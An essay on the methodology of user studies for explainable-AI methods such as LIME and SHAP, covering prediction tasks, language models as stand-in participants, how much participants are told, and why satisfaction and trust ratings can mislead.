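| No explanation | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Explanation | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 |

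The overall gain of two answers is small because a large benefit on the surprising items was partly offset by some harm on the others. If the test had contained only expected behaviour, the same explanation would have appeared to make people's predictions worse. Researchers should therefore include both kinds of item and report the results for each separately.

Researchers can also choose a model that is hard to predict from common sense. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, which people would predict poorly if they relied only on what they knew about the animals. One group saw no explanation, and another saw heatmaps of whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of what the classifier used. People who saw these heatmaps predicted the classifier worse than people who saw no explanation.

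### Language models as participants

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. The language model reads examples of another model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts that model's outputs on new inputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the language model can often make these predictions without using the explanations.

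Four language models were tested on predicting the outputs of text classifiers that sorted film reviews, news stories, professional biographies and expressions of emotion. Half of each classifier's predictions were wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. Some language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's predictions. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts are hard for both kinds of model to classify.

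On one set of film reviews, the language models nearly always gave the true answer, whatever else the researchers showed them, because they were classifying the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Telling one model to copy the classifier even when their answers differed generally lowered its score. LIME explanations significantly improved predictions for one of the four language models and significantly worsened them for another.

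Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" blocks this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately useless explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a biography classified as a surgeon's. It beat every real method of the same type because it revealed what "Class 1" stood for. Survey participants could likewise work out hidden class names from highlighted words such as "surgery".

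Explanations can help one language model predict another's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how three others would answer a second question about a passage, given each model's answer to the first. Telling it which sentence had most influenced the first answer raised the share of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the most influential word made almost no difference. The attributions came from MExGen, not LIME or SHAP.

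The largest gains, 18 to 24 points, came from the answering model's own step-by-step reasoning. But one model's reasoning also helped predict a different model's answers, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than insight into a particular model.

A language model can still help researchers pilot a survey. They can give it every item without an explanation, to find questions it can answer from general knowledge, and then with an explanation that only hints at the class, to check for leakage. They can also use it to find ambiguous wording and mistakes in the answer key. But it can't show how much a LIME chart will help people, because it may use different shortcuts and doesn't have to remember 16 examples or read a bar chart while tired. A pilot with a dozen people would reveal more about those problems.

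Poché and colleagues tested small language models, with at most 15 billion parameters, that did not reason step by step before answering. Stronger models may follow the instructions better, but they also have more background knowledge of the tasks, so researchers would still need to check whether the models' answers depend on the explanations.

### Asking whether a number will rise or fall

Saluja ruled out a simulation task for the 2021 survey because a sales forecast could be any number. A counterfactual question avoids this problem because participants only need to predict the direction of the change. For example, suppose the model forecasts 20 deals for December. If sales staff had spent more hours in meetings that month and everything else had stayed the same, would the forecast be higher or lower?

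The researcher finds the correct answer by changing that input and rerunning the model, so nobody needs to know how many deals the company would really have closed. The no-explanation group sees the inputs, the forecast and the proposed change, while the other groups also see a LIME or SHAP chart for the original forecast.

Lukassen and colleagues used a similar task with a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, they altered the three most influential inputs and asked whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or similar (a change of less than 5%). The participants, again language models, were right 53% of the time with SHAP values and 58% when they also had a written explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

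The researchers compared these scores with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers. But the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 weeks, so always answering "higher" would have scored 47%. Every participant had SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether those values helped.

A survey for people should change one input at a time and balance the answers:

| Change to the input | Forecast rises | Forecast falls |
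|---|---|---|
| Increase | 4 items | 4 items |
| Decrease | 4 items | 4 items |

Someone who believes that more meetings always bring more sales would get 8 of these 16 items right, the same as by guessing. The researcher should leave out changes that barely move the forecast, because the direction of such small movements is hard to predict and matters little in practice. The new values should also be plausible, since participants would learn little about how the model normally behaves from a month with more meeting hours than working hours.

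This task may favour LIME over SHAP. A red LIME bar for low meeting hours suggests that the forecast would tend to be higher if the hours moved into another range, while a SHAP chart doesn't indicate this. If LIME users score higher, that would show that LIME charts are better for predicting the effects of changes, but SHAP charts might still be better for other purposes.

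## How much should participants be told about the explanation?

Researchers have to decide which of the participants' questions to answer. In the 2021 sales survey, Saluja and colleagues answered questions about the cases by phone but would not say more about the LIME and SHAP explanations. They thought participants had to understand the charts on their own, and that extra information would defeat the purpose of the study and might bias the answers.

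### Arguments for and against the 2021 rule

The rule against helping participants makes sense if people will normally see the chart without help, for example in a letter refusing them a loan. If a researcher explains the chart and the participant then answers yes, the researcher's help may be the reason. Refusing to help is also easy to do consistently, whereas one researcher may explain SHAP better than another.

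But people who get no help may say no for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. The horizontal axis of the 2021 SHAP chart had no label, and adding one would have made the chart clearer without changing any SHAP values. People who use such charts at work can also usually read a manual or ask a colleague. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, several participants found SHAP's axis labels and units unclear, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation cleared up the confusion, and most then found the chart intuitive. Under the 2021 rule, some of them would probably have said no because they lacked a sentence or two of help.

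Withholding help from all participants affects some charts more than others. The LIME chart had coloured bars and the SHAP chart had plain dots, so the lack of help probably hurt the SHAP group more. LIME participants asked for a legend, clearer axes and a description of the algorithm behind the explanations.

The 2021 rule gives all participants the same help, but no help with the charts. A fair comparison requires only that they all get the same help, and a written page of instructions can provide that.

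### Four kinds of information

Instructions for reading a chart explain its colours, bar lengths, axis and starting value. Withholding them lowers scores only in the groups that see charts, which makes explanations look less useful than they could be. Including them causes a smaller problem, because the groups with charts get more reading and practice than the no-explanation group and may be more attentive as a result. Giving the no-explanation group an equally long page about the table of inputs would even this out. In a user test described in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), people who saw visual explanations named the lack of detailed instructions for interpreting them as the biggest disadvantage.

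Participants don't need to know about LIME's random samples or SHAP's averaging to find the longest bar, so leaving out how the method works hardly affects easy questions. The omission matters more when they have to say what a bar's length means, and people who don't know often over-interpret the chart. But a long technical account can lead more participants to answer yes for the wrong reason, because someone who reads that SHAP rests on a mathematical proof may feel that the chart must make sense. It can also give away test answers, as the note above the SHAP charts may have done in the experiment by Rago and colleagues. For lay participants, two or three sentences about what the numbers mean are probably enough.

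Every group needs to know what the features mean. If only the people with charts read definitions, the measured effect of the chart will include the effect of the definitions. If nobody reads them, a good chart may look useless, since a long bar for an unfamiliar feature explains little. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in the pilot for *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, which tested 80 computer science students on a diabetes dataset. Some students looked up the medical terms online or guessed. The researchers switched to income data with familiar features and let participants open a description of each one.

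Participants may want to know whether the model was right. Someone who has just learned that a forecast was accurate may find the reasons for it more convincing and say yes more easily. This could affect the groups with charts more, because only they have reasons to judge. Feedback after each case also teaches people without charts where the model tends to fail, which could shrink the gap between the groups on a later prediction test. If the study tests whether explanations expose mistakes, revealing the mistakes early would invalidate the test, which is why Malhi and colleagues did not reveal their loan model's bias until the end. It is usually best to give every group the model's overall error rate at the start and the results for individual cases only at the end.

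### How uneven help can create an effect

Suppose a chart has no effect at all, but a phone call with the researcher leads a participant to say yes to three more of the ten cases. People with charts have more to ask about, so 8 of the 20 call. In the no-explanation group, only 2 of the 20 call. The group with charts will then average

$$3 \times \left(\frac{8}{20} - \frac{2}{20}\right) = 0.9$$

more yes answers per person, all of it due to the calls. Help on this scale couldn't explain the gap of almost four yes answers between LIME and no explanation in 2021. It could easily hide or reverse a difference as small as the one between LIME and SHAP, which was 0.2.

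A helper who knows the hypothesis and can tell which chart the caller is looking at may unintentionally be more patient with some groups than with others. A friendly conversation may also make the caller more inclined to say yes out of politeness.

### Adding guidance to SHAP explanations

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, tested how much extra information helps. Their 80 participants, who knew little about AI or insurance, advised a fictional customer about the price a model had given her for car insurance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four versions of the page, all of which showed SHAP values on one card per feature.

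One version added information on how the model set prices and how to read the cards, an insurance expert's note on why each feature matters in general, and a card stating that the model didn't use the customer's gender. Another let people re-sort the cards and see what the price would be with other values. The third had both sets of additions, and the fourth had neither. Participants could see the page while they judged 22 statements as true or false, or answered "I don't know".

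| Version | Mean correct answers (out of 22) | Mean satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With added information | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With interactive features | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Across all four versions, the added information raised satisfaction by 0.72 points, a clearly significant increase. It raised the test score by 1.15 answers (p = 0.06), so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to a little over two answers. The interactive features also raised satisfaction, but not the test score.

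Even the small gain on the test may not reflect a better understanding of SHAP. Some statements were about which features affected Marianne's price, and people could have answered those without looking at a SHAP value, because the added text listed the information that the model used. The version with added information also changed three things at once, and Bove and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to separate their effects. All four versions included SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation, with or without guidance, is better than none. It only shows what guidance adds to an explanation.

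A survey can measure the effect of instructions for reading the chart by using three groups: one with no explanation, one with the chart alone, and one with the chart and instructions. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the instructions. The difference between the first and last is the total benefit of a chart with instructions.

### Letting participants ask questions

Some researchers let participants choose what they are told. In Mindlin and colleagues' main study, 200 people recruited online learned how a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a static report containing every explanation, including a LIME chart, examples of changes that would reverse the prediction, and the effects of changing one feature at a time. The other group got the same kinds of explanation in a chat window by clicking prepared questions. The questions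 and answers were fixed, so no participant depended on a helper's skill.

Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people. They then studied ten more cases with explanations, and after each one predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version. Finally, they saw the original ten people again and predicted the model's output for each.

The groups did about equally well on the first test, but the dialogue group did better on the last (p = 0.004). A random member of the dialogue group would outscore a random member of the other group about 65% of the time. The published figures imply that the p-value is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still convincing. The two groups did not differ detectably in how well they thought they understood the model, so a survey that asked only about that would have missed the benefit.

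Mindlin and colleagues included only 107 of the 200 people in their analysis. They dropped those who didn't finish, failed attention checks, rushed, or justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a random feature that the explanations always presented as the least important. The last rule is risky because a person who relied on this feature may have been paying attention but failed to learn from the explanations. If the static report produced more of these failures than the dialogue did, removing them would have made the dialogue's advantage look too small. The reverse is equally possible. The study also lacked a no-explanation baseline, so it can't show how much either format helped overall.

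*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) included a group without explanations. Its 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time. Four groups could also consult SHAP values and four other kinds of explanation. One group used a dashboard with a tab for each kind, and another used a scripted conversation. A third had a conversation that kept returning to the features the participant had named as important, and a fourth typed questions to a language model. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses (published them before collecting data) but added the language-model group later.

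| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted conversation | Adapted conversation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and the differences in overall accuracy were not significant. He et al. suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. They also report slightly better understanding with the scripted conversation than with the dashboard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

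Their objective measure of understanding compared the SHAP ranking with the three features that participants said had most influenced their own decisions. The language-model group scored significantly lower than the other groups that received explanations. But the measure shows whether people weigh features as the model does, not whether they understand the model. Someone who sees that the model relies on a bad reason, and ignores that reason, would score low.

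The training was also unequal, because everyone worked through a practice loan but only the groups with explanations got a tutorial about their interface. A tutorial on five ways of explaining an AI could make the AI seem more capable, so the training may account for some of the rise in switching, from 31% to about 57%. The no-explanation group could have had a tutorial of similar length about the loan data and the AI's advice. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the language model and the dashboard, since both groups had tutorials.

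The two studies may disagree about dialogue because they compared it with different things. Mindlin and colleagues' static report showed everything at once, while He and colleagues' dashboard let people open one explanation at a time. The benefit may come from choosing what to read next rather than from the conversation. This is only a guess, because the studies also tested different skills.

Dialogue complicates a yes/no survey because participants no longer all see the same explanation. One person may answer yes after seeing a single LIME chart, another after reading six answers about individual features. The researcher should at least record what each person saw. In Mindlin and colleagues' dialogue group, people who asked more questions about specific features understood the model better (a correlation of 0.51), though keener participants may have both asked more and understood more.

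### Adding a written explanation

Putting the chart into words can also help. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read written cases and made decisions about the patients before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came as results only, results with SHAP, or results with SHAP and a clinical explanation, with six cases for each form in a counterbalanced design. Clinicians accepted the advice more readily when it included the clinical explanation than in either of the other forms.

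Doctors' acceptance of a model's advice doesn't show that they understood the model. A clinical explanation adds medical reasons that a SHAP chart doesn't contain, and doctors may accept the advice because those reasons match their training. Testing whether the text helped them read the chart would have required questions about the chart with right answers.

In the survey for *ContextualSHAP*, lay participants found SHAP charts easier to understand with a text written for the particular case than with a generic one. Experts found only a marginal difference between the two and preferred short texts. These results are also ratings, and fluent text can raise ratings without improving judgment.

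According to Digital Health Insights, a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* had primary care physicians and lay people look at images of skin lesions with different kinds of help, including an AI prediction alone and a prediction with an explanation written by a language model. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the written explanations increased confidence even when the model was wrong, and that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. Lay people became more accurate with every type of explanation, but largely because they deferred to the AI. The physicians did best with the prediction alone.

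Lukassen and colleagues looked for the same problem in written explanations of SHAP values, but their judges were two older language models, so the results are only a hint about people. The judges estimated the size of a forecast's error. They were right 45% of the time without a written explanation, 48% with a matching one, and 46% with one that described a different week. None of these differences was significant. Average confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the matching explanation and to 3.90 with the mismatched one, although the second rise narrowly missed significance.

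In another test, the researchers corrupted the inputs so that the forecasts became unreliable. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts when they had no written explanation but only 15% when they had one, because the text described the corrupted SHAP values as if they made sense. A survey that adds text to a chart should therefore include some cases where the model is wrong, and a group of participants who read text written for a different case.

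### A script for the whole survey

For a loan survey with the 16 balanced cases described earlier, every participant could begin with the same page:

> You will see 16 past loan applications. A computer model estimated the risk that each applicant would not repay, and refused every loan with a risk above 50%. We chose these cases so that the model was wrong about half of them, which is much more often than usual. "Missed payments" means bills paid over 30 days late in the past two years. After each case, we will ask whether you understand why the model gave its estimate. Answer "yes" if you could tell a colleague which items mattered most and whether each raised or lowered the estimate. Both answers are equally useful to us.

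The SHAP group would then read a second passage:

> The chart starts at 20%, the model's average estimate for a large group of past applicants. Red bars raise the estimate and blue bars lower it. Longer bars have larger effects. Together, the bars lead from 20% to the estimate for this applicant. The bars may be different for another applicant.

If the researcher calculates the SHAP values against a single reference applicant, as in the earlier loan example, the first sentence should describe that applicant instead.

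The LIME group needs a passage of similar length that uses the same colours and explains the ranges beside the bars. It shouldn't say that the bars add up to the estimate. The no-explanation group can read about the units and layout of the table. If the survey tests whether people wrongly apply one chart to every applicant, the last sentence of the SHAP passage would reveal the answer. The researcher should then leave that sentence out for everyone or compare groups with and without it.

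Practice should use a different model, such as one that estimates taxi fares, so that the example doesn't reveal what the loan model relies on. People with charts could say which item had the largest effect and whether it raised or lowered the estimated fare, then see the right answers. People without charts could answer two questions about a table of taxi journeys. Everyone should continue whatever their score, because removing only those who misread a chart would make the explanations look more helpful than they are.

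Practice questions also let researchers check whether the instructions worked, which they can't tell from the length of the training. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, nurses had an hour of training, and 82 of 156 regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules. The researchers recorded how often the nurses viewed the explanations but didn't test whether they interpreted them correctly.

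A pilot will reveal most of the questions that participants are likely to ask. Bove and colleagues tried their questionnaire on four people first and adjusted the wording. The researcher can add the answers to the instruction page before the main survey starts, then follow a few fixed rules:

- Participants send questions in writing, and the researcher logs each one with the participant's group.
- The researcher fixes technical faults for anyone.
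- If the instruction page answers a question, the researcher sends back the relevant sentence unchanged.
- For anything else, the reply is that the researcher can't add to the instructions until the end.

If the researcher finds a serious gap in the page partway through the study, they should correct it for every group at once and analyse the earlier participants separately. The published results should include how many questions each group asked, so that readers can judge whether some groups got more help than others.

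The researcher should start the debriefing by asking participants what was unclear, because they can no longer say what confused them once someone has explained it. The researcher can then reveal which predictions were wrong, describe any bias built into the model, and disclose any empty or mismatched explanations. Participants who saw no explanations could look at a few explanation charts. If participants come from the same university or company, the researcher should ask them not to discuss the cases with anyone who has yet to take part.

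## What do satisfaction and trust ratings add?

After the last case, most surveys ask participants how satisfied they were and how much they trust the model. These ratings are easy to collect, and they measure whether people like an explanation enough to use it, which a comprehension test doesn't. But researchers make a mistake when they treat the ratings as evidence that an explanation helps people understand the model.

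### Items and scales

A Likert item is a statement that people rate, for example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). A multi-item scale combines several items on the same subject, and a person's score is the sum or average of their ratings.

A single rating is noisy. One participant takes "satisfied" to mean that the chart looked good, another that it answered their question, and someone who feels halfway between 3 and 4 has to pick one. Averaging several items cancels out some of these accidents. If the items have an average correlation of *r* with each other, the reliability of an average of *k* items is

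$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If the average correlation between items (*r*) is 0.4, one item has a reliability of 0.40, three items 0.67 and eight items 0.84. Noise also hides differences between groups, so a researcher needs about twice as many participants with one such item as with eight. Saluja and colleagues used one 0–5 rating for satisfaction and another for user experience.

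Averaging doesn't remove response bias, though, unless some of the items are negative.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a scale that many later researchers have used. Participants rate statements about an explanation of how a tool works, including that it "has sufficient detail", "seems complete" and "is useful to my goals".

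The evidence for its validity is thin. At a meeting of researchers in explainable AI, 35 people judged whether each draft item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and they largely supported the items. But most of them were computer scientists or other researchers, not the lay participants who usually fill in the scale. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, was a good 0.86. (The paper also gives an average correlation of 0.71 between items, which doesn't fit, because eight items that correlated so strongly would have an alpha of about 0.95.)

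Hoffman and colleagues then asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored much higher, but with so few people the difference narrowly missed significance (p < 0.08). The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements. This made the test easy, since a misleading explanation in a real survey may look clear.

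The draft scale had one negative item, which said that the explanation contained irrelevant details. Many raters found that item confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues recalculated their results without it. The other items are all favourable to the explanation, so the scale can't distinguish people who are satisfied from people who agree with everything.

The scale also overlaps with reported comprehension. One item begins "I understand this explanation", and another asks whether the explanation lets people judge when to trust the tool. If people who answer yes to "Did you understand?" also score high on satisfaction, that is partly because both measures ask about understanding. People may also give similar answers to questions about different qualities. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations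 in 30 scenarios, and their ratings for satisfaction, trust, completeness and consistency mostly rose and fell together.

### Satisfaction, trust and reliance

Researchers often group several different things under satisfaction or trust:

| What the researcher measures | How |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | "This explanation has sufficient detail" |
| Satisfaction with the survey | "The application was easy to use" |
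| Trust in a prediction | "I trust this forecast" |
| Trust in the model | "I trust this model to forecast sales" |
| Reliance | Whether people follow the model's advice |

Satisfaction and trust ratings can easily differ from what participants understand or do. In the 2021 study, the group without explanations liked the application best but understood almost nothing. A participant may also trust a model in general but doubt its forecast for December, or distrust it but follow its advice because they have no better idea.

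Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire is an established scale for measuring trust in a model. *GANterfactual*, a 2022 study of explanations for chest X-rays, used two of its items, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the AI system". Körber considers one or two items enough when people have not used a system before, which is true of most survey participants.

Hoffman and colleagues reviewed older trust scales and found that those tested for reliability had high alphas. A high alpha shows that people answer a scale's items consistently, but their behavior could still differ from their answers. Researchers also disagree on what trust is. According to the review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, some measure it with one question, some count how often people agree with the AI, and others ask separately about the system's competence, benevolence and integrity.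 Two papers that both report "higher trust" may therefore have measured different things.

### When is more trust an improvement?

If a model is wrong about a loan applicant, an explanation that makes people trust that prediction has done harm. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) therefore argues that explanations should raise trust only where it is justified. Average trust can't show this, as an invented example with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions makes clear:

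| Mean trust in the prediction (1–5) | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chart A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Chart B | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Chart A raises average trust by one point but doesn't help anyone tell good predictions from bad ones. Chart B is much more useful, even though it leaves average trust unchanged.

Researchers can make the same comparison for reliance by counting how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated ward stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they did not stop all the unsafe ones.

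People can do well on this only if they have a way to check the model. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) notes that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people verify the output. Participants in the 2021 survey had rescaled figures from a company they didn't know, so they could hardly have told a good forecast from a bad one, whatever chart they saw.

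### A trusted explanation that hid more errors

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known evidence against relying on ratings. Online workers looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI made a recommendation for each meal, and six of the recommendations were wrong.

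In the main condition, 65 people saw two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the study, in counterbalanced order. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four photographs of meals the AI had categorised as similar.

| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Mean helpfulness (1–5) | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
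| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the AI significantly more when its explanation listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that explanation. A researcher who collected only ratings would have recommended it, but people caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes when the explanation showed similar meals.

Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up. The experiment compared only two kinds of explanation, neither of them LIME or SHAP, so it shows that ratings can be misleading but not how often they are.

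Ratings also depended on the task. Another 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the meal. They trusted the AI more with the similar meals (3.55 versus 3.40), although they predicted equally well with both. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can skim it. If so, adding a simulation task to a survey could change which explanation people say they trust more.

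### LIME, SHAP and the wrong ranking

In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested LIME and SHAP using free software they built for running such studies. The 371 participants, about 30 in each condition, each made 20 decisions about loan applicants or criminal defendants and then filled in a survey. Some saw only the applicant's or defendant's details, some also saw the model's prediction, and the rest saw both plus a chart from one of four feature attribution methods (LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients). The last two calculate attributions from how the model's output responds to small changes in the input.

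The table shows the loan results. The two error columns are percentages of all decisions, so they add up to the percentage of decisions people got wrong.

| | Correct | Followed a wrong prediction | Rejected a right prediction | "I trust the system's predictions" (1–5) | "I understand the process" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 23% | 14% | 3.27 | 3.18 |
| LIME | 60% | 27% | 13% | 3.57 | 3.97 |
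| SHAP | 76% | 20% | 4% | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 55% | 29% | 16% | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 74% | 17% | 10% | 2.90 | 3.20 |

(The statement about the process is shortened.)

LIME and SmoothGrad, whose users were the least accurate, received the highest ratings for both trust and understanding. People with LIME charts followed more wrong predictions than people who saw no chart, but felt they understood the process much better. Ma and colleagues write that the ratings generally support the objective results, but the ratings for the loans contradicted them.

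The accuracy figures need some caution. People with SHAP charts did better than the model itself, which was right 67.5% of the time, but they spent only 3.7 seconds on each case, less than any other group, so it is hard to credit their accuracy to careful use of the charts. The published margins of error also appear to treat each person's 20 decisions as if 20 different people had made them, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. SHAP's advantage disappeared for the defendants, where accuracy was 57% with SHAP, 58% with LIME and 55% with the prediction alone.

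The differences in trust are small enough to be due to chance. The gap between LIME and SHAP on understanding the process is larger, but with 16 questions in the survey, one or two gaps that size would not be surprising by chance. So the study doesn't establish that people do better with SHAP than with LIME, but it is another case where someone relying on ratings alone would have chosen a different method as the best.

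### Doctors' ratings and what they did

Two studies of intensive-care doctors compared ratings with behaviour. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to choose doses of two drugs for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's suggestion, or that suggestion with a feature-importance explanation.

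The AI's suggestion shifted the doctors' doses of intravenous fluid by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one, so the explanation added no detectable influence. Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

This result shows that rated usefulness is a poor measure of reliance. Nagendran and colleagues conclude more broadly that it casts doubt on self-reports as a way to evaluate explanations. But a doctor could find an explanation useful because it exposed bad advice, and then ignore the advice. Some participants did comment that the features the AI had relied on made no physiological sense. Sepsis treatment also has no agreed best dose, so the researchers couldn't tell whether following the AI was a good decision.

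For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), the same team put 19 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and recorded where they looked. The doctors rated the explanations at 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of the four kinds of explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at each one. They looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe (962 looks on average, against 704 for safe advice), but almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself.

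With 19 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.46 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate one. The doctors may also have needed only a glance to understand a clear explanation. Still, the high ratings would have been misleading about how much the doctors consulted the explanations when the advice was dangerous. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) similarly argues that, for X-rays, ratings of trust and usefulness can't show whether people went back to the image to check.

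### Cases where ratings and performance agree

Satisfaction and trust ratings sometimes agree with performance. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025), people played a game in which they chose plants to feed an alien. Some received no explanations, and others received counterfactual explanations from one of two methods. With the team's own method, people performed better, understood more, and were more satisfied and trusting. However, only 70 of the 101 participants successfully completed the experiment.

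*GANterfactual* gives a less clear result. Its 118 participants predicted whether a model would diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray, using either LIME, another kind of heatmap, or a version of the X-ray altered to change the model's diagnosis. People with the altered X-rays predicted the model far better than people with LIME and were also more satisfied. They did not trust the model significantly more (p = 0.07), and the paper suggests that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified. But a p-value this close to the significance threshold is poor evidence that the two groups trusted the model equally.

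In the 2025 pension experiment, satisfaction ratings were even less informative than ratings of how much the explanations had helped. Shymanski and colleagues asked people to rate three statements about the AI agent, such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations". The groups with real and empty explanations gave almost the same ratings, and an equivalence test showed that any difference was probably less than half a point out of seven. Satisfaction was also almost uncorrelated with people's errors (−0.07).

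Satisfaction with the practice session did correlate with errors (−0.39), with participants who made fewer errors tending to give higher ratings. But participants had seen their errors and bonus payments after each problem, so these ratings too may mainly reflect that feedback.

### The 95% who wanted explanations

In the 2021 no-explanation group, 95% said explanations would make the predictions "more satisfying/trustable". Saluja and colleagues conclude from their trust results that explanations can "massively increase the trust" people have in a model.

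But this group saw no explanations, so the 95% figure measures their wish for explanations rather than any effect on trust. People who struggle with a form will mostly agree that instructions would help, whatever the instructions turn out to be like. The question also combined satisfaction and trust, so someone who thought explanations would be more satisfying but no more trustworthy had to give a single yes or no for both.

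The difference between 95% and 55% also doesn't show that trust fell when people saw real LIME charts, because the two groups answered different questions. The LIME group was asked whether the explanations were good enough for them to trust the predictions, and someone whose trust rose after seeing an explanation could still answer no.

As with understanding, measuring an effect on satisfaction or trust requires asking every group the same question. People in the no-explanation group said whether they could trust the predictions as they were, but the paper's results don't include their answers.

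Other researchers have compared ratings with and without explanations, and the effects were much smaller than 95% suggests. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 3.56 out of 5 with explanations and 3.17 without. Both groups also rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" after every meal, averaging 3.84 with explanations and 3.67 without. In Ma and colleagues' study, LIME and SHAP users trusted the loan model slightly more than people who saw only its predictions. They trusted the model for defendants slightly less (3.07 with LIME and 3.00 with SHAP, against 3.29 with predictions only). None of these differences was clearly more than chance.

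The 95% still suggests that people who see only a forecast would like an explanation for it, which may justify the work of designing one.

### When to ask for ratings

Ratings are useful for comparing displays that people understand equally well. In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* (2026), for example, people were most satisfied with visual and interactive explanations, while comparisons with the rest of the population added little. This helps designers, because people will probably stop opening a chart they dislike. Like the yes/no answers, ratings can also help identify a chart that needs fixing or, when compared with test scores, people who are confidently wrong.

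The order of the questions matters. Someone who has just told the researcher that they trust a model may feel committed to saying that they understand it too. Asking about trust after every case can also turn a question about understanding into one about whether the prediction was right. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because it changes as people see a model succeed and fail, but in a comprehension survey this can wait until the main questions are over:

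1. Participants see the cases and answer the yes/no question after each one.
2. They take the comprehension test without learning their scores.
3. They see a few new cases, half of them with wrong predictions, and for each one make a decision and rate their trust in the prediction.
4. They rate their trust in the model, then the explanation if they saw one, and finally the survey itself.
5. They learn their scores and which predictions were wrong.

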